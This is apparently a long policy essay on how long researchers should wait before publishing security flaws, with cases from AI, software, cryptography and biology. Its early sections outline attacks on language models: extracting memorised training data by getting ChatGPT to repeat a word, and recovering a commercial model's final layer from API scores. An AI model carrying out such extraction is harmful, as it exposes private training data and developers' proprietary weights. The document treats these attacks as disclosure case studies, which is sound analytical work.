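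OpenAI blocked the trick. When 404 Media tried it for *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that it still worked on a version of the model offered through Microsoft's cloud service. A company can fix a model on its own servers for all users at once, but only if it applies the fix everywhere the model runs.

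Even a complete block would have solved only part of the problem. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between an exploit, one particular way of attacking a system, and the vulnerability that makes it possible. Filtering out requests to repeat a word stops the exploit. The vulnerability is that language models memorise text and still hold it after being trained not to recite it, and nobody could fix that in 90 days. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), a later version of the research by Nasr, Javier Rando and colleagues, describes two attacks that recover thousands of training examples. A waiting period can therefore end with the exploit blocked and the vulnerability still there.

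*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how a paying customer could copy the last layer of a commercial model. To choose the next word, a language model scores every entry in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, perhaps a few thousand, so the scores are not independent of one another. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out the list's length. With more calculation, they can use the same data to recover the layer that turns the list into scores, up to a mathematical transformation they cannot determine. For two older OpenAI models, this cost less than $20.

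Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others that might be, about their attack. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models and deleted the data afterwards. The attack used an option that let customers make chosen words more or less likely and then see the resulting probabilities. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Restricting that option also affects developers who use it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's answers within a fixed format. The researchers waited until these changes were in place before publishing the paper in March 2024.

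At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues permanently withheld the length of the shorter list for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then in wide use, though they published it for models that OpenAI had retired. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published on 14 March, within days or weeks of the first paper, they estimated the withheld length at about 4,096. They also suggested that outsiders could use such measurements to hold AI companies to account, for instance by checking whether a company has quietly changed its model.

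According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, Carlini's team came up with the method in 2020. It stayed out of public view for more than three years, until two groups published it in the same month.

In both of these cases, the researchers could identify the companies that needed to act, and those companies could change their own servers. Nasr's team could warn the makers of LLaMA, but because that model's weights were downloadable, the makers had no way to repair the copies that other people were already running.

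### Proposals for a common reporting system

The researchers in these cases also had to work out for themselves whom to tell and what the rules were. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and more than 30 colleagues proposed a common system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted researchers to report AI flaws on a standard form, so that developers could quickly reproduce a problem and judge its urgency. They asked developers to accept reports about all kinds of flaws, as many already did for ordinary security bugs, and to promise not to sue or ban people who tested their models in good faith. They also called for a shared channel to pass each report to everyone it might affect, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

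The last of these ideas, a shared channel for notifying developers, would change publication windows the most. If a flaw affects five developers and a researcher tells only one, the other four learn of it on the day of publication, at the same time as attackers. A shared channel would warn all five earlier, but telling more people also raises the risk of a leak.

Developers and governments have since adopted parts of such a system. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. The agreement helps the member companies but gives independent researchers no way to take part.

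A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. Members of the public can report them too. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, and the poem trick almost certainly would not have qualified. The state may also keep the reports confidential, so the law does little to settle when the public should learn of a flaw.

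Transluce's policy of August 2026, which sets a 60-day limit for security vulnerabilities, comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues had in mind, but it binds only Transluce. In the Irregular case a few weeks earlier, four developers disclosed the same issue separately, which showed that much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted was still missing.

### Google DeepMind's six-month hold

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has used a waiting period for a different purpose. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish and now imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*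 (2025).

The papers that DeepMind reportedly held back fit that explanation well. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the company blocked some papers altogether, including ones that revealed sensitive information about its Gemini models or compared them unfavourably with competitors. Worry about misuse might explain why a company would hide how a model works, but hardly why it would hide a rival's better test results.

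Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI later built its GPT models on the design it introduced. The remark suggests that the lesson Google drew from publishing it was mainly about competitors.

DeepMind also reportedly stopped the publication of research on weaknesses in other companies' systems. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions OpenAI's models, and ITdaily reports that DeepMind wanted to avoid appearing hostile. If that is right, the decision is worrying for safety, because the established way to handle a flaw in another company's product is to tell the company privately and publish later, as Nasr's team did with ChatGPT.

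DeepMind replied that it still shares a great deal of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers on security vulnerabilities, but publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw. The two attacks described above partly support this account, since DeepMind researchers worked on both.

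Nicholas Carlini, who took part in both, gave a less reassuring account when he left DeepMind for Anthropic a month before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He had a strong interest in the matter and kept the details of his complaints private. But few junior researchers could have forced their papers through, so the published papers are weak evidence of how many others were held back.

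Commercial pressure on DeepMind has grown since then. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and his successor in running the laboratory day to day reports directly to Google's chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some engineers saw this as a loss of independence, while a Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. By then Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI and had repeatedly missed its deadlines for releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro. Falling behind gives Google more reason to guard its remaining advantages, although it also means that Google has fewer secrets its rivals would want.

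In November 2026 DeepMind staff protested against another restriction, contracts that forbid them to criticise the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one who thought that the public often learns about AI's harms only because employees speak out. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it doesn't enforce the clause against former employees and that new recruits now sign a different contract. These clauses don't delay papers, but they matter here because the public learned of the six-month hold from current and former employees.

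### Judging a delay from outside

Hardly anyone has checked whether these delays reduced harm. *Staged release* identifies only one analysis of the practice, Shevlane's dissertation, which set out to explain how the GPT-2 release worked and how other researchers responded to it, not to measure the harm it prevented. Nobody outside DeepMind can begin to assess whether its six-month hold reduced harm, because the company has not published a list of the papers it delayed.

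A useful evaluation would need only the date of the discovery, the dates others learned of it, the date each defence was ready, and any sign that somebody else had found the same thing. Nasr and colleagues published several of these dates in a short note at the end of their post.

The reasons for a delay are harder to check than the dates, because developers often have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". Its motive for asking Carlini and colleagues to leave out one number about GPT-3.5 Turbo is just as unclear. The number roughly indicates the model's size, which would interest a competitor, and it might also slightly help an attacker.

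Like Brundage and colleagues, Crootof wants developers who withhold details to give their reasons publicly. Crootof also wants them to say what the system can do, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI did both with GPT-2, which allowed outsiders to debate and test its reasons, and in some cases reject them. In DeepMind's case, outsiders had to rely on what seven scientists told a newspaper.

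## The case for waiting

People who favour waiting argue that defenders should hear about a flaw before attackers do, because if both hear on the same day, the attacker will usually finish first. An attacker needs only one working attack, while a defender has to write a repair, test that it doesn't break anything else, ship it, and then wait for users to install it.

### A head start for defenders

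*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely attackers and defenders are to complete each step in a given week if both use Claude Mythos Preview. By its estimates, an attacker who already knows of a flaw needs about four weeks on average to build an attack. The defender needs about seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch, and users need another nine to install it everywhere. The weekly probabilities for attack and repair come from a panel of AI-simulated experts, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

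According to Landolt and colleagues, telling defenders about a flaw first works only if attackers do not already know of it, the maker patches it before anyone else finds it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw. AI now makes all three conditions harder to meet. The researchers propose giving defenders each new model before everyone else. In their calculations, a head start of about 168 days made attacks roughly a fifth less frequent than releasing the model to both sides at once. But they assumed that attackers could not get the new model during those 168 days, which sceptics of waiting doubt.

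*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long to delay disclosing ordinary software flaws. In the model, the best delay is long enough for the software's maker to produce a patch and short enough to make it hurry.

Anthropic and OpenAI relied on the head-start argument in December 2026, when they withheld their methods for attacking some of the internet's cryptography. They wrote in their joint statement that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They are also adding safeguards to their models, including those they sell, to prevent anyone from using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards are sensible because keeping a method secret does little good if a customer can use the same company's model to find it again.

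Silvanovich defends waiting more cautiously. She thinks its benefits are shrinking but that some remain in the short term, which is partly why Project Zero is cutting its deadline in steps.

Apart from allowing time for repairs, waiting gives experts time to assess how dangerous a result is. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the public should have waited for independent cryptographers to assess Anthropic's lattice results before reacting to them. A correct mathematical proof doesn't by itself show that any real system is in danger. The need for assessment supports a wait of days or weeks, about as long as the two weeks those results took to appear. Even that wait caused trouble, because the website that appeared for the cryptographers' review group fed the rumours it was meant to calm.

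### Who gains from publication

The head-start argument assumes that publication would help attackers and that a defence is possible. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain how to check both assumptions. They offer a framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research would help the people who would misuse it more than those who would stop them. They wrote soon after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from software security.

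How much a paper helps attackers depends largely on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and years of training.

Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency may not need the paper, and a complete amateur can't use it, so a delay mainly holds back the people in between. Publishing ready-made code extends the zone to less skilled attackers. AI tools probably lower both the minimum and maximum skill levels in the zone, since a coding agent can help a weaker attacker turn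 a paper into an attack and help a moderately skilled one do without the paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the common argument that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. If every group reasons this way, every group publishes, so each should ask what rule it would want the whole field to follow. This is a good way to choose a norm, but a team estimating how long its own result will stay secret still needs to consider rivals who don't follow the norm.

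Under the framework, how much publication helps defenders depends on how many more people would then work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, how hard it would be to spread, and whether defenders would have learned of the problem anyway.

Most of these questions have favorable answers for software flaws. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely, and reaches users over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own, so publishing it helps them less.

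Publishing a flaw in mechanical locks gives defenders little help. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would help defenders even less, because it helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone design a better shelter.

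### Why AI research resembles software security less than people assume

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful, very hard to give up, and impossible to fix with a software patch.

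Shevlane and Dafoe give two reasons to doubt the common reply that defenders can use AI to detect AI. First, attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. When the makers of Grover, a model that generates fake news, filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Second, a detector that works may still be impractical. A fake-voice detector might require a company to monitor its calls and would sometimes flag real people.

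They add that the defenders who most need a finding are often large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own. These companies may well make the discovery themselves, and would then learn little from its publication.

These arguments weaken the case for publishing at once, but they don't all support a publication window. A window reduces harm if somebody can finish a defence before it ends. If no defence exists, as with some viruses, a 90-day wait only delays the danger by 90 days, and the choice is between publishing and keeping the finding secret for much longer. If a company can fix the problem on its own servers in an afternoon, a wait of a few days is enough. The case for a window of weeks or months is strongest when a defence is possible but takes time to build or install.

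Several of the best-known findings of 2026 are of this kind. The PHP flaws needed patches and some preparation by hosting companies. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding have a known remedy, the post-quantum standards, but adopting them widely is slow. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about AI research applies less to these findings than it did to GPT-2, because the risk is to software, even though an AI found the flaws.

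Their framework covers only security. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public oversight of AI laboratories, which could justify publishing a result even if it helps attackers somewhat more than defenders.

### Time to adapt before a capability spreads

Some defences take longer to build than any embargo on a single finding would last. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, considers what happens when an AI system gains a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Building the most capable model gets more expensive every year, but once one model has reached a given level of ability, matching it gets cheaper very quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

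Toner concludes that trying to prevent such an ability from ever spreading would fail and would require increasingly intrusive surveillance. She proposes using the time before it spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Utilities could learn about the coming threats and change their security practices, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from a major cyberattack.

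She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a new ability, or researchers can predict it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Earlier prediction doesn't require withholding anything.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged more effort to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

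Toner was writing about access to models, but her argument also implies a limit on how long a publication window can be useful. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate in *Beyond Glasswing* that freely downloadable models lag the best models by about eight months. If one of the best models finds a flaw today, someone with a downloadable model may be able to find it in eight months. A two-year embargo on that flaw would probably provide little protection in its last 16 months.

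Ee and Kraprayoon support giving defenders a head start but worry about how defenders will use it. They compare the head start to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. China vaccinated too few elderly people in that time, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. They also point out that Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model mainly to large, capable organisations, while many hospitals and water utilities lack the staff to use such a tool even if they get access.

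Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### A simple model of exposure

The value of a head start depends on how fast the notified group can protect systems and how soon attackers get the finding anyway. A small model with invented speeds of protection makes this easier to see. On any given day, harm is the share of systems still exposed multiplied by the chance that attackers have the finding. The total harm H is the sum over all days:

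H = ∫ E(t) × A(t) dt

Here t is the number of days since the discovery, E(t) is the share of systems still exposed, and A(t) is the chance that attackers have the finding. The unit is the exposure-day, which is one day during which attackers have the finding and every system is still exposed.

If the discoverers publish immediately, attackers have the finding for certain, so A(t) is 1 from the start. Everyone can work on protection, and the share of exposed systems halves every 30 days. The total is 30 / ln 2, or 43.3 exposure-days.

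Now suppose the discoverers wait 90 days. During the wait only the notified group can protect systems, and exposure halves every h days. Attackers have the finding only if they rediscover it or it leaks. If that happens at a constant daily rate r, the chance that they have it by day t is 1 − e^(−rt). On day 90 the discoverers publish, attackers have it for certain, and the remaining exposure halves every 30 days. With k = ln 2 / h, the total is:

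H = (1 − e^(−90k)) / k − (1 − e^(−90(k + r))) / (k + r) + 43.3 × e^(−90k)

The first two terms give the harm during the window, and the last gives the harm after it. For example, if the notified group halves the number of exposed systems every 30 days, one eighth are still exposed at publication on day 90, so the harm after publication is 43.3 / 8, or about 5.4.

The table uses a low estimate (5.7% a year) and a high estimate (one third within 90 days) of the chance that attackers get the finding early. These correspond to daily rates of about 0.00016 and 0.0045. Both estimates come from the evidence on rediscovery discussed in the section after next. Because of rounding, some rows add up to 0.1 more or less than their totals.

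| Policy | Exposure halves during the window every | Chance that attackers get the finding early | Harm during the window | Harm after publication | Total exposure-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | no window | certain | none | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Wait 90 days | 30 days | 5.7% a year | 0.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Wait 90 days | 30 days | one third in 90 days | 4.7 | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| Wait 90 days | 300 days | 5.7% a year | 0.6 | 35.2 | 35.7 |
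| Wait 90 days | 300 days | one third in 90 days | 14.0 | 35.2 | 49.1 |

If the notified group works as fast as the whole public would, waiting cuts the harm by 87% when the chance of rediscovery is low and by 77% when it is high. With a group that fast, waiting can never cause more harm in this model than publishing at once, however quickly attackers find the flaw.

A group that works ten times more slowly has protected only 19% of systems by day 90. Waiting still cuts the harm by 17% if rediscovery is slow, but raises it by 14% if rediscovery is fast, the only one of the four cases in which delay makes things worse. For this group, a 90-day wait neither raises nor lowers the harm when attackers have about a one in five chance of getting the finding during the wait.

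If the discoverers notify nobody, no one protects anything during the wait, and the total is 43.9 or 59.3 exposure-days. Such a delay, which a company might impose for commercial reasons, therefore increases the harm even when rediscovery is slow.

The same formula shows how long to wait. Waiting another day reduces the total as long as the chance that attackers already have the finding is below 30 / h, the notified group's speed as a fraction of the public's. For the slow group, that fraction is one tenth. The chance reaches one tenth after 23 days at the high rediscovery rate and after about 21 months at the low rate. When the group is slow and rediscovery is fast, even the ideal 23-day wait lowers the total only to 42.2, so it hardly matters whether the discoverers wait briefly or not at all.

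Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies a related problem, in which a developer gives selected defenders an AI model before releasing it to everyone. The head start succeeds only if those defenders put protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and attackers get a substitute at a rate of λ, the chance of success in a window of τ years is:

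μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The value of a one-year window depends on how quickly defenders and attackers work. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, the window succeeds only 11% of the time, and no extension can raise the chance above one in nine. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, in which defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the formula gives the same window a 70% chance.

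Commey also raises the possibility that withholding a model would delay defenders more than attackers. A government agency might steal the model or use a foreign equivalent, while a small organisation that needs it for defence can do neither. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Giving defenders a head start came out best in 31% of them, and immediately releasing the model's weights with safeguards came out best in 44%. These shares depend heavily on the choice of assumptions, and they are not probabilities.

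### What the exposure model leaves out

The exposure model's most serious omission is the link between protection and secrecy. It treats how quickly the notified group acts and the chance of a leak as independent, but protecting more systems usually means telling more people, and a repair that reaches users can reveal the flaw to attackers. The best case in the table, rapid protection with almost no leaks, may therefore be the hardest to achieve. A company that can fix everything on its own servers has the best chance of achieving it.

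Other simplifications make waiting look worse than it is. The model treats every rediscoverer as an attacker, although the second finder may be an honest researcher, as Wiz was in the PHP case. It also continues the waiting period for the full 90 days even if attacks begin, although real discoverers could publish early. But another simplification makes waiting look better. The model assumes attackers have a working attack on the day of publication, though they may need days or weeks to build one. Defenders could use that time to protect systems, which would help most if the discoverers published at once, while every system was still exposed.

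The model also assumes that every repair works and that all systems are equally important. Defenders may ship a faulty patch, and some systems will never get a repair. Defenders may also protect the most important systems first, which would prevent more harm than the model suggests. The model also leaves out the benefits of publication beyond faster protection, so it implies that the discoverers should never publish when the notified group is as fast as the public. That is a good reason not to use it to set an actual publication date.

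The model's inputs raise three questions about any real finding: how soon others will find the same thing, how often such secrets leak, and whether defenders who get a head start use it. Two more questions concern what the model omits or assumes: what everyone else loses because of the wait, and who should decide how long to wait and whom to tell first.

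## The cases against waiting: publish at once, or do not publish at all

Critics object to waiting periods for opposite reasons. Some would publish at once because they think capable attackers often have a finding already, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant. Others would never publish findings that nobody can defend against, because they worry that waiting would only postpone the harm.

### The argument for publishing at once

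The argument for full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw to everyone with no waiting period, predates computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs publicly picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain, and some people complained that he was teaching burglars. Charles Tomlinson replied in his 1853 treatise on locks, which drew on Hobbs's work, that burglars already knew far more than anyone could teach them and that only honest owners were unaware of the flaws.

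Computer security researchers took up the argument in the 1990s. At the time, CERT/CC kept reports of flaws private until the software's maker had a fix, and it set no deadline, so some makers took a very long time. In 1993 frustrated researchers started Bugtraq, a public mailing list for describing flaws in full. They reasoned that a software company loses little when attackers break into its customers' computers, so it can ignore a secret flaw, but a public one embarrasses it. Publication also lets users protect themselves before a patch exists, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. The fixed deadlines in use today are a compromise between private reporting and immediate publication.

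AI has given advocates of full disclosure a new argument. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the open-source cloud software OpenStack, began a debate among maintainers with a message titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. His projects were receiving a flood of reports about flaws that researchers had found with language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find these flaws just as easily, and to stop handling them under embargo.

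Several people who replied thought he should. Bachmeyer (2026) argued that a language model will give a similar answer to anybody who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat flaws found this way as "already publicly known". Tarreau (2026), who works on the security of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote that "Embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed for as long as maintainers hold back a fix. He doubted that restricting the strongest models would help much, because he thought a determined attacker could find the same flaws more slowly by running a small model several times, and that speed matters mostly to the people seeking protection. Allard (2026) wrote that embargoes had "always been a very poor idea".

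The Linux kernel developers made this view a rule. Tarreau (2026) proposed the wording in May, in *Documentation*, and it now appears in the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. Under this rule, anyone who finds a bug with AI's help must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, calling these bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". He added that a private list makes the duplication worse, because reporters can't see one another's reports. Coopersmith (2026) pointed to similar views among the maintainers of three programs that look up internet addresses.

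There are also practical reasons to publish at once. Stanley reported that his projects were accidentally breaking more of their own embargoes because they were handling so many reports in private. Some developers were also pasting embargoed details into public AI services for help with the repair. Many more people could work on a report if he made it public on arrival. The kernel developers likewise think that a small closed group tends to write worse fixes, because it has fewer ways to test them and may overlook how people use the software.

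In cryptography, openness is also how people decide which systems to trust. No one can prove that a widely used cipher is secure. People rely on it because many experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, makes this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She argues that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny, and that nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories or one country. If those who discover a weakness keep it secret, everyone else will go on trusting the flawed system and may still be installing it.

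### What publication adds for attackers

The best reply is that even if somebody else can find a flaw, many attackers still won't have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 attackers would use a flaw if they knew of it and that 5 have already found it. Maintainers need 40 days to repair it in private, but only 10 with public help. If they work in private, 5 attackers have the flaw for 40 days, or 200 attacker-days. If they publish at once, 500 attackers have it for 10 days, or 5,000 attacker-days.

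Publishing at once is better than waiting only if more than 125 attackers, a quarter of the total, already have the flaw. As in the exposure model, this threshold depends on how much faster public repair is than private repair. Kernel developers have received several reports on the same day, which shows that the flaws are easy to find but not what share of attackers has looked for them. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, on jericho.blog, rightly points out that the known finders are only the ones who came forward.

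Some of Stanley's colleagues doubted that AI had made such flaws trivial to find. They told him that public AI services are slow and expensive, so assuming a stranger will find the same flaw amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. They also estimated that text typed into these services takes about six months to reach a new model, twice as long as his projects' longest embargo. Stanley ended up somewhere in the middle and would keep reminding colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

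The sharpest objection came from a bug reporter who posts as ROI AI (2026). He had reported about a dozen problems to OpenStack and was dismayed when the project made a serious one public. He wrote that he would not have reported it if he had known this would happen. He also said he was using language models to collect sensitive details that careless engineers had left in public discussions. He said the new openness made this much easier, and a criminal could do the same.

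Even the kernel developers withhold some information. They forbid reporters to post the reproducer, a piece of code or a set of steps that triggers the bug, though maintainers may ask for it privately. This is sensible because the reproducer saves an attacker the most work. But the developers note in the same documentation that AI tools can often write a reproducer themselves, so withholding it probably protects users less than it used to. For bugs that are still secret, the developers also allow a delay of up to 7 days after the fix is ready, or 14 in exceptional cases.

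Tarreau himself repairs flaws straight away and releases the new version, but leaves unneeded details out of the public description of the change. This gets the repair to users quickly without explaining the flaw to attackers. Someone who relies on such projects complained that it also hides important fixes from the people who need to install them. Greg KH, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered that a European law will require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027, though that does little for anyone before then.

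Goldwasser does not oppose every delay. She calls responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond to it, and she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing down research. Her argument about scrutiny is also compatible with a waiting period that ends. Cryptographers can't test a result that is never published, but they can still spend years attacking one they receive a month late.

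Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their own methods in a joint statement that defended testing their models on cryptography. They cited Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding the methods only gains some time.

### The argument for never publishing

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be detailed, like the genome of a deadly virus, or just an idea that a capable person can develop alone. Drawing attention to something already public can also cause harm. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were easy to make.

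The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks that some pandemic research would be just as dangerous to publish after any waiting period. His paper *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) warns of a future in which thousands of people could assemble a virus from its published genome, using DNA ordered from commercial suppliers. Once scientists had shown that a particular virus could cause a pandemic, any of those people could release it. A vaccine would come too late. Even with extremely fast work, the first Covid-19 vaccine authorised in a Western country came about 11 months after the genome was published, and by then the disease had killed some 1.5 million people.

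Esvelt would therefore prefer that nobody ran the experiments that identify such viruses. He argues that defenders can prepare without knowing which virus to expect, because the most useful defences work against almost any virus: better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, and monitoring that can spot an unfamiliar pathogen as it spreads. So publishing a list of the dangerous viruses would help attackers a great deal but defenders rather little.

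He doesn't apply this to all hazardous biology. In 2014 he and his colleagues publicly described how gene editing might spread an altered gene through a wild population, before they tried to build such a system. Unlike a new pandemic virus, the altered gene would spread slowly, over many generations, and other scientists could release a second one to counter it.

Gregory Lewis and colleagues take a less absolute position in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They want scientists to judge the danger before an experiment begins, ask how much the result would help good and bad actors, and release it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. In one of their cases, an Australian experiment published in 2001, researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed many vaccinated mice. By the time anyone asked whether to publish the result,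 several people already knew it.

In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) argues that AI researchers should sometimes withhold results permanently or never produce them. He assumes that some people will always want to misuse whatever is technically possible, and that misuse will require less skill as ready-made tools spread. One of his examples is software intended to infer a person's sexual orientation from a photograph. To whatever extent such software works, a 90-day delay would not protect the people it exposes, because they can't change their faces.

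Those who favour permanent secrecy can also point out that publication is irreversible, while a team that stays silent can still publish later if a defence appears. When nobody knows whether a defence is possible, this is a good reason to keep waiting past any date chosen in advance.

### Why permanent secrecy often fails

Permanent secrecy fails if any later researcher finds the same thing and publishes it. At the exposure model's low rate of rediscovery, 5.7% a year, a secret has a 56% chance of lasting ten years. At the high rate, one third every 90 days, it has a 19% chance of lasting one year and about a 4% chance of lasting two. A decision never to publish would then probably only delay publication, for a period nobody has chosen, and defenders who were not told the secret are likely to be unprepared when it comes out.

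Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out that a danger is smaller than it looked, as happened in another of Lewis and colleagues' cases. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department announced a new type of botulinum toxin. They left out its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. In 2015 other researchers who had studied the bacterium reported that a standard antitoxin neutralised the toxin. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the discoverers believed, but their belief was wrong, and it took longer to correct because few people had the means to test it.

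The withheld cryptographic weaknesses raise the same problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as calling the discovery new and "valid". This is some outside confirmation because the centre works for neither company, but its information came from the US National Security Agency. For the lattice results that Anthropic published, Goldwasser could tell readers exactly which family of systems the attack leaves untouched. No independent cryptographer can do that for the withheld weaknesses, so the public has to accept what the companies and two governments choose to reveal.

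### Where the two camps disagree

Those who advise publishing at once and those who advise never publishing disagree largely because they have different findings in mind. They make different assumptions about whether a defence exists, how soon others will find the same result, and how much publication would help an attacker.

| Finding | Can defenders build a defence? | How soon will others find it? | How much would publication help attackers? | Advice that fits |
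|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Linux bug found with a common AI tool | Yes, often quickly | Often the same day | Little, if the reproducer stays private | Publish at once |
| The critical PHP flaw of August 2026 | Yes, in about two months | A second firm found it | A lot | Wait |
| Proof that a certain virus could cause a pandemic | Not in time | Slowly, if few laboratories look | Enormously | Never publish |
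| The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026 | Yes, but installing it takes months or years | Two companies found weaknesses separately | Unclear from outside | Disputed |

Esvelt and Tarreau might well agree about the same finding, because Tarreau's case depends on repairs that he can make and release himself, while Esvelt's depends on there being no repair. The considerations can also conflict, as when a result has no defence but others will soon find it. Such a result is dangerous under any policy, and its discoverers can probably help most by warning people in general terms and working to limit the damage.

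Cryptography is harder to classify. A defence nearly always exists, because engineers can replace a broken system with one built on different mathematics. Knodel recommends designing products so that this replacement is easy, which would shorten the time engineers need. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, thinks that even if every form of it failed, people could adapt by falling back on older methods that require a shared key, at considerable inconvenience.

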